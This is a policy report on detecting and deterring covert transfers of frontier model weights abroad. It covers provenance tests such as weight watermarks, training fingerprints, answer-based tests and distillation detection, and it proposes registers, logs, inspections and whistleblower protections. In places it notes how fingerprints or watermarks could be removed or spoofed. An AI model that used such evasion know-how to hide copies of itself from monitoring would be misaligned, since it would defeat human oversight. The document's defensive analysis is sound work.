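Some features of these cases apply directly to a frontier developer. Foreign subsidiaries and sister companies gave the sellers a legitimate reason to move technology, much as ordinary hosting would give a developer a legitimate reason to move weights. Officials and compliance staff often knew only what the people making the sale chose to tell them. Much of the technology was also digital. Cadence's customers downloaded software, and the engine software went from the United States to Canada and then to China without a licence.

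Transferring model weights may require less repeated contact than these exports did. Cadence's technicians serviced equipment on the Chinese campus, Kongsberg signed a five-year service agreement for the Soviet machines, and Williams promised his buyer continuing support. Each contact added witnesses and records. A buyer with competent engineers could run a copied model without further help, so a single transfer of weights might leave much less evidence than any of the company cases.

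Physical size also affects how easily an export can be discovered. Each of the first four Toshiba machines was two storeys high and weighed more than 220 tonnes. Workers had to ship and install them, and intelligence agencies could look for them in a particular factory, whereas a copied model could be running in any of thousands of data centres.

Weights lose value much faster than machine tools, which makes late discovery less useful. Google took 587 days to find Ding's first uploads, more than six times the 93-day lead that closed models currently have over open-weight ones. If he had taken a frontier model, its general advantage would have disappeared long before Google noticed. Discovery could still lead to punishment and prevent the sale of a successor model.

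Stolen hacking tools resemble model weights most closely, because both can be copied almost for free and are most valuable while new. But defenders who learn which tools leaked can fix the software flaws those tools exploit, which makes every copy less useful. A leaked model has no comparable fix. Its developer can stop further transfers, but the first copy will keep working for as long as its holder has chips to run it.

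## Recognising transferred weights in use abroad

Investigators cannot take back a copied model, but they can try to prove where it came from. Weight files provide the strongest evidence, while answers from a public service provide weaker, statistical evidence. Surprising AI capability abroad is, on its own, little more than a reason to look further.

### Marks hidden in the weights

A forensic watermark is a hidden pattern that a model's owner adds to the weights to recognise a copy later. The owner uses a secret key to choose many weights and moves each one slightly up or down. Without the key, the altered weights look like any others.

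The changes can be tiny because they add up. Suppose that *R* weights carry one bit of the message and that weights in that layer typically vary by σ. Brown and colleagues changed each weight by

γ = 6σ ÷ √*R*.

To read the bit, the owner adds up the chosen weights, reversing the sign of those that the key moved down. In this sum, the changes total *R* × γ = 6σ√*R*. The weights' original values mostly cancel out, typically leaving about σ√*R*, so the mark is about six times as strong as this noise. With 10,000 weights, each change is 6 per cent of the normal variation.

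The researchers marked one block of weights in a single layer and assumed that other layers would behave similarly. The mark carried a 128-bit message recording when and where the copy was made, down to the data centre or server. They added extra bits so that a decoder could repair errors, and shaped the pattern so that later training would be less likely to erase it. Once the data was loaded, computing the mark took a tenth of a second on one Nvidia A100 chip.

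After the marked model was trained on another 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 per cent of the raw bits had changed, and the decoder recovered the whole message. A developer could therefore easily give each data centre a differently marked copy, and a mark found abroad would show which site to investigate.

However, 1.2 million tokens is very little training. The makers of Llemma, a public mathematics model, trained it on 750 billion tokens beyond those used for Meta's Llama 2, 625,000 times as many. Brown and colleagues also did not test whether someone could deliberately remove the mark.

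### Fingerprints left by training

Investigators may also recognise a model that nobody marked. Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them survive in the finished weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) looks for these traces in the order of a layer's hidden units, the small elements that do its calculations. This order is arbitrary, because two units could swap places, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers.

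The basic test has three steps:

1. Take the same layer from both models and pair each unit in one with a similar unit in the other.
2. Check whether the pairs follow the original order, so that unit 1 matches unit 1, unit 2 matches unit 2 and so on.
3. Calculate how likely that much agreement would be if the two models had started from unrelated random numbers.

With only ten units, random pairing would reproduce the exact order once in 10! = 3,628,800 attempts. Real layers have thousands of units, so even partial agreement is strong evidence.

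The researchers compared 21 public models with the same design as the 7-billion-parameter Llama, which gave 210 pairs. They identified all 69 related pairs, including those involving Llemma. The best versions of the test gave probabilities too small for the computer to represent. In a separate check, the tests did not link two models that the researchers had trained on the same data from different random starts. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, the model that leaked from Mistral in January 2024, derived from Llama 2.

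Shuffling the hidden units defeats the basic test, so Zhu and colleagues built a second version that pairs the units in two ways and checks whether the pairings agree. Shuffling affects both pairings equally. This version still recognised a related model after the researchers had retrained any one of the model's 32 main processing blocks from scratch. It doesn't give exact probabilities, as the basic test does, but its results for 141 pairs of unrelated models looked like chance, as they should.

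Other work supports the idea that a training run leaves lasting traces. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a fingerprint that differs between models trained from different random starts, even on identical data, and that survives further training on very different text. *SELF* (2025) found that its fingerprint still identified a version of Llama 2 after so many weights had been removed that the model performed worse than an older type of network. *SELF* also warns that somebody could alter a copy to resemble an unrelated model, so investigators should run more than one test before accusing anyone.

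*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) reported an average correlation of 0.927 between certain features of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, and concluded that Huawei's model appeared to derive from Alibaba's. Huawei denied it. Even a high correlation, unlike Zhu and colleagues' exact probabilities, does not measure how often unrelated models would look this similar.

### What answers alone can show

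The operator of a foreign service is unlikely to hand over its weights, but anyone with an account can ask it questions. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model gets wrong confidently, whatever the order of the options, and on which an unrelated model rarely makes the same error. Correct answers are little help because good models share them. In one example, a relative of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as Qwen to 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so for 10.

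The method was tested on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models with between 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, it found 87.8 per cent of related ones, compared with 19.4 per cent for the best older methods. One of these came from *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), which had reported more than 90 per cent precision and 80 per cent recall in its own tests. Much of the gap came from differences in how the models were prompted, so a published error rate may not hold for a service that gives its model unfamiliar instructions.

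Even a 1 per cent error rate is too high for a search through many services. Suppose that investigators test 1,000 foreign services, one of which runs a covert copy:

- Expected correct alarms = 1 × 0.878 = 0.88.
- Expected false alarms = 999 × 0.01 = 9.99.
- Chance that a given alarm is correct = 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 9.99) = 8 per cent.

The test is better suited to checking a service that investigators already suspect. Zhang and colleagues say that it should not be the only basis for attribution. They also assumed that the operator would not tamper with the answers, but someone hiding a stolen or secretly purchased model might well do so.

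Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, instead test what a model has memorised. Language models memorise text from late in their training slightly better than text from earlier. Developers usually shuffle their training data at random, so a model that predicts the later passages of a training run better than the earlier ones probably descends from that run. The researchers tested more than 40 modified versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the probability of so strong a match arising by chance was at most one in 100 million. The test also worked when the researchers had only the model's text output. The results also suggested that the documentation of one widely used Pythia model names the wrong training data.

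### Why distillation confuses the evidence

A distilled model, or student, learns from the answers of another model, its teacher, and can pick up the teacher's habits. Zhang and colleagues count a student as related to its teacher, so a match in their test cannot show whether a foreign service is running a copy of the original model or a student distilled from it. Zhu and colleagues' test treats student and teacher as unrelated, because the student started from its own random initial weights.

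| Evidence | Covert copy | Distilled model | Separately trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the weights | Present, unless someone removed it | Absent | Absent |
| Weight comparison (Zhu and colleagues) | Common origin | No common origin with the teacher | No common origin |
| Unusual wrong answers (Zhang and colleagues) | Usually match | May match | Rarely match |
| Watermark in the text of answers | Absent if the new holder uses its own software | Often inherited | Absent |

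The last row concerns a different kind of watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. The developer's software adds this pattern as it generates each answer, so the pattern is not stored in the weight files. A copy running on other software would not produce it, but a student model trained on marked answers may learn it. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports a test for such students, using models with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. For every teacher model, the test detected 96 to 100 per cent of the students at a threshold that allows 5 per cent false alarms. Finding this pattern in a foreign model would therefore suggest distillation.

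*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify a model's "teacher", the model whose answers it was trained on. The method requires an earlier version of the suspect model but no watermark. It measures which possible teacher's answers have become more predictable to the newer version. It picked the right teacher for all 19 students the researchers had trained and for seven public models distilled from DeepSeek's R1. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

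The method is much less reliable when investigators don't know whether any distillation took place. It was right 60.5 per cent of the time for teacher models that the researchers had not used to set the threshold, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It also failed completely to identify R1 when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning. Many closed models show users only a summary of their reasoning, so the method may work worst for the American models that governments most want to protect.

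### The accusations of 2026

American accusations against Chinese developers this year have mostly concerned distillation. On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (TechInformed, *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*). In June it told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 such accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges (Atlantic Council, *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*, 2026). On 8 September three US agencies, including the FBI, named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says the advisory lists the American models that each company targeted and describes how the companies disguised their requests. Later that month OpenAI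 also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

Records of accounts and requests can show that somebody collected answers, but not how much those answers improved a model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about the advisory and Anthropic's figures. Distillation also involves transferring far less data than copying the weights. At 2 kilobytes per exchange, the average message size used earlier, 29 million exchanges total 58 gigabytes, less than 3 per cent of the 2-terabyte model.

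The most disputed case is Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July the White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 (Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that the evidence was lacking, and some credited Kimi's own technical innovations (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The timing gives the sceptics some support because, after the June suspension, the public had used Fable 5 for only about three weeks when Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in Shanghai on 20 July. However, a developer can train on another model's answers at the very end of development.

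Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights, so Anthropic could compare them with Fable 5's. A match would be strong evidence of copied weights. Without a match, distillation and independent development would both remain possible, and investigators would need the answer-based tests to distinguish them. Outsiders cannot make the comparison because they do not have Fable 5's weights.

The difference also matters in law. In his April testimony, Lohn said it was uncertain whether American laws on computer misuse, copyright or economic espionage prohibit distillation. He also mentioned a routine in leaked Anthropic code meant to poison models trained to copy Anthropic's product. If a developer planted a quirk in its model's answers and the quirk appeared in a rival's model, that would be good evidence of distillation, but it would not show that the rival had the weights.

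### A strong model without a known training run

Outsiders often can't see long training runs. This weakens Redwood's argument that a very capable model would look suspicious without one, which holds only if most such runs are visible. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Nvidia chips, which it could obtain because Chinese companies still have older chips and some chips have got past export controls. Companies can also rent computing power abroad or use smuggled chips, and they have good reasons to keep quiet about both.

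Training also keeps getting cheaper, and a developer rarely has to start from scratch. It can improve an open-weight model, perhaps by using another model's answers. The best open-weight models are only about three months behind the best closed ones, so a foreign company that suddenly matches the leading closed model of a few months earlier may have started from an open-weight model. If investigators can get the company's weights, they can check this by comparing them with those of public models.

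A simple calculation shows how much suspicion a surprising model deserves. Suppose that before seeing it, investigators think there is a 1 per cent chance that its owner has a covert copy. They expect such an owner to show unexplained capability 90 per cent of the time, and an innocent owner 30 per cent of the time, because so much computing is undisclosed. The chance of a covert copy is then

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) = 0.029,

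or about 3 per cent. If better information about chips and training runs reduced the 30 per cent to 1 per cent, the same observation would raise the chance to 48 per cent. These inputs are invented, but they show that Redwood's argument depends mainly on how much governments know about legitimate training. The suspicion would be stronger for an owner with few engineers, no earlier models and a system that made the same odd mistakes as one particular closed model.

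### When only a government uses the copy

Outsiders cannot query a model that an intelligence service keeps on an isolated network, but they might still obtain text it wrote, such as a leaked report. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested whether text alone can reveal which model produced it. They repeated the last part of the original model's training several times, with the data in a different order, to create variants. Text from the original model should fit that model better than it fits the variants. In a test using the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and only two variants, the probability of such a fit arising by chance was typically about 0.14 per cent for 640 tokens of text, though results varied widely.

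The method would be expensive for a frontier model. If the original cost $100 million to train, repeating the last 2 per cent of training would cost about $2 million each time. In tests on very small models, the method also stopped working once the new holder had trained the copy further, even with only 1 per cent as many documents as were used to train the original.

A human source inside the foreign service could provide better evidence, and would need to bring out only part of the model. Brown and colleagues' watermark fits in one layer, and Zhu and colleagues can compare single layers. Without the model's files, its text or a source, outsiders can only observe effects such as unusually successful break-ins, which could also come from skilled people using an open-weight model.

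### When the developer holds the key

All the strongest tests need something from the developer: the watermark key, a reference copy of the weights or the order of the training data. These tests work if the developer is a victim of theft, but leaders who ordered the transfer could supply the wrong key, offer an altered reference copy or claim they never watermarked the model. They could also send an unmarked checkpoint abroad. Fingerprints left by the random initialisation of the weights are more useful in that case, because checkpoints from the same training run share them, but investigators still need a genuine copy for comparison.

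Police who already had enough evidence for a warrant could seize a copy of the weights from the developer's servers, unless the developer's leaders had deleted it. If the model was on public sale, officials could also put the same questions to the developer's service and the foreign one, but they could not do this with an unreleased model.

An outside body could avoid much of this difficulty by collecting the evidence before anyone is under suspicion. For each new model, the developer would deposit:

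- the watermark keys and a record of which mark went to which site;
- the weights of one or two layers;
- a set of questions with the model's unusual wrong answers;
- the order of a small part of the training data.

Kuditipudi and colleagues propose something close to the last item. For example, a developer that wanted to keep most of its data private could disclose only the relative order of its Wikipedia articles, so that a third party could check the result of a test. A thief could not run the model using the deposited material, but the keys would need careful protection because they might help someone remove the marks.

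The developer might prefer to keep the material and deposit only its hash, as with the access logs described earlier. Its leaders then couldn't alter the material without being detected, but they could still refuse to produce it or claim to have lost it. The outside body needs to hold the material itself if the leaders may be complicit.

The body also has to check that the deposit belongs to the right model. Leaders planning a transfer could submit layers from a different model, or never disclose the one they intended to send. The body could put the deposited questions to the running service, and a trusted server set up for inference verification could compare the deposited layers with the weights in use. Neither check would find a model that the developer had kept entirely secret.

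### What proof can still achieve

Identifying a copy can support a prosecution, show which site the files left from and help stop later models from being transferred. Governments could impose sanctions on a company that sold access to the model, though sanctions would have little effect on a foreign intelligence service. Proof of a model's origin can also clear a developer that trained it honestly, which matters when accusations may lead to sanctions.

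Deposited fingerprints would probably help most before a sale, by making discovery more likely. In the earlier example, a 10 per cent chance of discovery put the executives' minimum price at $2 billion. If deposits raised that chance to 15 per cent, the minimum would rise to $3 billion. The increase might be much larger if the buyer planned to sell access to the model, because anyone could then test it, and close to zero if the buyer kept it on an isolated network.

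## How authorities could monitor developers

Deposited fingerprints are useful only if someone outside the company holds them and checks that they are genuine. No authority currently has that job, and no standing American law requires developers to list where they keep closed models. Several authorities could still find out a lot about a particular transfer once they suspected it.

### Who can see what today

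| Authority | Power to demand records | Power to enter premises | Incident reports | Knowledge of where weights are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Yes, for exports | With a warrant or consent; abroad, with the host government's agreement | Voluntary disclosures | Only if it asks about particular exports |
| FBI | Yes, through subpoenas and warrants | With a search warrant | Tips | Only during an investigation |
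| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | No | No | Voluntary | Only if the developer volunteers it |
| California | Only the attorney general's general powers | None in its AI law | Within 15 days, for a short list of incidents | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | Yes, through a disclosure statement | None in its AI law | Within 72 hours, for the same list | Not yet |
| European Commission | Yes | None in its rules for general-purpose models | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | It can ask |

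American companies must keep records of their exports for five years, even when an export needs no licence. If weights count as software or technology under the export rules, BIS could ask a developer for details of every copy it has sent abroad since 2021. That would be an easy first step, and lying in reply would be a crime. But BIS would be relying on the developer's own account, as Japan's government relied on the company's in the Toshiba case.

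FBI agents can search a developer directly, but only after persuading a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. This is hard to show while most exports of closed weights need no licence.

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models, mostly under voluntary agreements with developers. Its staff have technical skills that an export investigator may lack. Lohn suggests using CAISI and the National Security Agency to share intelligence about theft with developers. That would help a company that wants to stop a transfer, but it could also warn executives who had ordered one.

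The European Commission has the broadest formal powers over the models themselves. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let it demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, test the model and ask for its source code. It can fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Act's voluntary code of practice, while Meta refused. Signatories promise to keep an internal registry of the devices and locations that store unreleased weights, and to report serious security breaches, including exfiltration of weights, within five days. The Commission could ask for that registry, so it is closer than any other authority to having a list of copies. But it would see only what the company had entered, and it might not pass the information to Washington.

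### What California and New York require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the duties in both laws apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's copy of the Californian law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties".

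That wording clearly covers a transfer by a dishonest engineer, but probably not one that the chief executive has approved. The companies' own promises probably have the same gap. Developers also don't have to say where their weights are, and this part of the framework doesn't apply to models they have already released.

The duty to report incidents is even narrower. A developer must report the exfiltration of weights only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a foreign intelligence service could steal an entire model without the developer having to report it. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same limit. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 also did not cover this year's OpenAI hack, and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks its narrowness was a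 mistake.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither fine would deter the executives in the earlier example, whose minimum price was $2 billion. But both states also punish developers that break their own frameworks or make misleading statements about them. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that no weights will leave the country without the board's approval, and its chief executive sends a copy abroad without it. The state attorney general would then have a case even if federal law required no export licence.

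From 1 January 2027, large developers in New York must also file a disclosure statement naming their main owners. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires them to renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model is transferred. A developer could secretly sell a copy of the model and keep ownership of it, so the sale might not trigger a renewal. The statement could still help authorities identify a foreign buyer that paid by investing in the company. A private company must name everyone with a stake of 5 per cent or more, but a listed company only has to name holders of at least 50 per cent.

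The statement must also include any other information required by the responsible office, part of New York's Department of Financial Services. The office might therefore be able to ask where developers keep their weights without a new law, although a developer could argue in court that the question exceeded the office's authority. The penalty for leaving a false answer uncorrected is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, so the answers would be more useful as evidence than as a deterrent. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office has already opened registration.

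Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and California's governor has announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A rule requiring developers to report where they hold model weights would fit naturally into such standards.

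### Which employees the law protects

SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the law or a catastrophic danger. The term covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible.

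A security specialist who protects weights from theft probably qualifies, but an engineer who copies files between data centres or an accountant who notices a strange payment probably does not. The engineer and the accountant are at least as likely as the specialist to come across a covert transfer.

These employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any worker who reports what they reasonably believe is illegal conduct. But a secret transfer may be legal, and an engineer who reported one might then have no protection unless it broke the developer's published framework. The law firm Davis Polk points out that New York's act has no whistleblower protections.

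SB 53 deals better with accusations against executives. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report problems inside the company. They must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, but need not share a report with anyone accused in it. If a dismissed employee shows that reporting contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

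In the earlier example, each of twelve witnesses had an average 2.5 per cent chance of reporting a transfer, which made the chance of at least one report 26 per cent. If protecting every employee doubled each witness's chance to 5 per cent, the total would rise to

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46,

or 46 per cent. Rewards might raise it further. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. If BIS had a similar scheme, a penalty the size of Applied Materials' $252 million would earn the whistleblower at least $25 million. Rewards also attract false reports, but investigators can check a named model and data centre fairly quickly.

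### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
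3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) found only a vague reference to future laws or regulations.

On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), by 31 December each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. No deadline applies to the auditors' work.

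The four layers and the new deadlines do not explicitly cover who holds the weights or whether copies go abroad. The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes controls that stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". Those controls address misbehavior by an AI system, but an executive can send a model abroad even if it behaves as intended.

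The accord also leaves the auditor's role vague. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's company sells such assessments and would benefit from strict rules, but the criticism seems fair. An auditor who helped design a company's controls, or who agreed to examine only some of them, could still satisfy the accord.

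Even a thorough auditor would report to the board committee and would have no stated duty to inform the government. The independent directors would at least learn of a foreign copy that the chief executive had hidden from them. Amazon and Microsoft, whose data centres run other developers' models, did not sign.

The standards due in January could close part of this gap. Companies could require their auditors to compare the list of approved copies with the access logs and to tell the government about any foreign copy missing from the list. Another opportunity comes in mid-February, when the 120-day term of the administration's AI task force ends. Gold (2026) writes in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force has commissioned a report on several risks, including "model control and accountability".

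### What a monitoring system could contain

The US government has required some of this information before. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers of the most powerful models report how they protected the weights and who owned and possessed them. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the order as defunct. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* adds that he told officials to end the Biden administration's other measures to regulate advanced models.

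A fuller system could have eight parts.

| Part | What would raise suspicion | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of copies | Someone finds a copy that is not listed | Undeclared copies that nobody finds | Staff time and a sensitive list to protect |
| Advance notice of foreign deployments | A copy goes abroad without a notice | A notice that lies about who controls the site | Delays to product launches |
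| Logs held by cloud providers or auditors | The logs and the register disagree | Drives that someone carries out by hand | Storage and expert reviewers |
| Surprise inspections | A declared site has extra copies or broken seals | Sites that nobody declared | Skilled inspectors and disruption |
| Protected whistleblowers | An employee describes a hidden transfer | A small, loyal group | Some false or malicious reports |
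| Financial and corporate records | An unexplained payment, contract or owner | Favours, free copies and private payments | Intrusion into ordinary business |
| Intelligence | Evidence from the buyer's side | A careful buyer on an isolated network | High spending, and secrets that prosecutors cannot use |
| Chip location checks | Chips are far from their declared site | Chips that are lawfully abroad | Extra work for chip designers |

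The register should list sites rather than individual machines, because a large service loads the same weights onto thousands of servers. Each entry would give the model version, the address, the operator, the people who control the keys and the dates when the developer created and deleted the copy. If the leading developers together had 20 closed models, each at 25 sites, the register would have 500 entries, which a small office could manage.

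Executives could still leave a copy off a register, but they would then be lying to the government. A register also lets honest employees see which copies their company has declared, and an engineer who has to send a model to a new data centre could ask for the notice number.

Developers could make routine copies to registered sites immediately and record them the same day. They would need to give a few days' notice only before using a new site, operator or key holder. This would cause some delay when a developer urgently needed extra computing capacity, so the rules would have to allow late notice in an emergency. Officials should look closely at companies that use this exception often.

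Logs kept by an outside cloud provider are valuable because the developer's leaders cannot edit them. The provider can record how much data went to a site, even if it cannot read the encrypted files. If the logs show 2 terabytes going to a building registered as an office, authorities should ask why. When Google runs its own models, it is also the cloud provider, so an outside auditor would have to hold the logs.

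Inspections can test whether the register is accurate. Suppose that a developer has 50 declared sites, one of which has an extra copy, and inspectors visit 5 sites at random each year. They have a 10 per cent chance of visiting the right site in a given year. After three years, the chance is

1 − 0.9³ = 0.27,

or 27 per cent, assuming they recognise the extra copy when they get there. That is modest, but it is similar to the chance of discovery at which large fines begin to deter a seller. Inspectors would need a legal basis for entering. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that American workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. A judge can issue one under a neutral inspection plan without evidence of a crime, so Congress could probably create a similar scheme for frontier developers.

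Financial records would be most useful for detecting a large sale. A listed company would find it hard to hide a $2 billion payment from its auditors, but they might never see $4 million in cryptocurrency, the most that Peter Williams stood to receive. They would also see nothing unusual in a foreign government offering a developer cheap electricity, even if it was in exchange for a model.

Chip location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a random message, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

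*d* = *c* × *t* ÷ 2,

where *c* is about 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. The check can therefore expose a chip that has moved from Virginia to another continent.

Lohn mentions a bill that Representatives Foster and Huizenga introduced last year to collect information on chips' locations. He accepts that the method has downsides and that people may find ways around it, but thinks some sacrifices are worthwhile because smuggled chips are so valuable. The case for location checks is weaker for weights, because a chip's location does not reveal which model it runs, and a buyer needs only 16 accelerators, which it may already own legally. The checks would be more useful for finding a company that was secretly training a successor or building a large service.

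A register, advance notice and wider whistleblower protection would probably give the most information for the least money, because each makes the others more useful. Inspections and outside logs cost more but would make it harder to lie on the register. Intelligence gathering is the only measure that does not depend on someone in or around the developer, so it would matter most if leaders kept the secret within a small group.

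### How the task differs from counting plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has spent decades checking that states do not secretly divert nuclear material, so its methods look like a natural model. Its inspectors compare the material that a plant should have with what they measure. If *B* is the stock at the beginning, *R* the amount received, *S* the amount shipped and *E* the stock at the end, the missing amount is

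*M* = *B* + *R* − *S* − *E*.

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15. It should have 105 kilograms. If inspectors find only 97, 8 kilograms are missing, roughly the amount the IAEA considers enough for one nuclear weapon.

The same calculation fails for model weights because, unlike physical material, they can be sent abroad as a copy while the original stays in place. If a developer has 12 registered copies and secretly sends a thirteenth abroad, inspectors will still find all 12, and *M* will be zero.

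Monitors therefore have to count how many times the weights are copied. For example, if the weights are encrypted and special hardware controls the keys, monitors can compare the number of new sites that received a key with the number of new sites on the register. If 40 new sites received a key and the register lists only 39, the developer has to explain the difference. This count is reliable only if no unencrypted checkpoint exists outside the system.

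Digital records have one advantage over plutonium measurements, which are never exact. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 per cent could lose 80 kilograms without a clear discrepancy. A log counts key releases in whole numbers, so even a difference of one is visible.

The IAEA also uses seals and cameras, which are easier to adapt to model weights because they record events instead of measuring stocks. Inspectors could seal the drive bays and unused network ports of machines that hold weights, and a broken seal would show that someone had opened them. Detecting a transfer in time would be harder. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, but a copied model could be running abroad the same day. Recovering the model might not help either, because whoever returned it may have kept another copy, which a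 plutonium thief can't do.

### Why most alarms would be false

Monitoring has the same false-alarm problem as the search through foreign services described earlier, because covert transfers are probably very rare. Suppose that developers make 10,000 lawful transfers of weights a year and one illicit transfer. The monitoring system wrongly flags 1 per cent of the lawful transfers and has a 90 per cent chance of catching the illicit one:

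- Expected false alarms = 10,000 × 0.01 = 100.
- Expected correct alarms = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9.
- Chance that a given alarm is correct = 0.9 ÷ 100.9 = 0.9 per cent.

More than 99 in 100 alarms would be false, so an alarm would be a reasonable basis for questions, but not for arrests or a public accusation. If each alarm took 40 hours to check, 100 alarms a year would take 4,000 hours, or the work of two or three people.

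A second signal improves the odds greatly if it is independent of the first. Imagine that the first alarm comes from unusual network traffic and the second from an auditor who compares the site's ownership with the register. If the second check has the same error rates and investigators act only when both raise an alarm, the results are:

- Expected false alarms = 100 × 0.01 = 1.
- Expected correct alarms = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
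- Chance that a double alarm is correct = 0.81 ÷ 1.81 = 45 per cent.

| Signals required | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the transfer | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 90% | 0.9% |
| Two | 1 | 81% | 45% |
| Three | 0.01 | 73% | 99% |

Requiring more signals gives investigators greater certainty but causes them to miss more transfers. If they required three, more than a quarter of illicit transfers would go undetected. They could avoid many of these misses by asking questions after one signal, inspecting after two and bringing charges only on stronger evidence.

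The calculation also depends heavily on the two checks being independent. If an engineer forgets to register a new data centre, the missing entry could falsely trigger both an unusual-traffic alarm and an ownership alarm. If 30 per cent of the first check's false alarms also set off the second, there would be 30 double false alarms a year, and a double alarm would be correct less than 3 per cent of the time. Two software tools that read the same company log therefore provide much weaker evidence than one tool and a witness.

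Illicit transfers may also be rarer than one a year. If one happens every ten years, then when two independent checks both raise an alarm, they are correct only about 7 per cent of the time. Better record-keeping would still help, because most false alarms would presumably come from ordinary mistakes.

### Objections to monitoring

Developers would worry first about trade secrets. A register could reveal how many models a company has, how large they are and where it plans to expand. Logs held by an outside company would be even more sensitive if that company were a rival. Google and Amazon, for example, run Anthropic's models while also developing their own.

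A monitoring body doesn't need most of these secrets. Its register can identify unreleased models by code number and omit their architecture and training methods. An independent auditor could combine the logs and report only discrepancies. Both state laws already exempt safety incident reports from public records requests, and a federal law could do the same for the register. Some risk would remain because officials and auditors may later join a competitor.

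The danger of a central list is harder to dismiss. Foreign spies could use the list to find every copy of every frontier model and perhaps to identify the site with the weakest protection. In wartime, the list could also help an enemy choose targets, a real concern after Iran's threat to the campus in Abu Dhabi. Governments do lose sensitive records, and Lohn's examples of data theft include the US government's personnel files.

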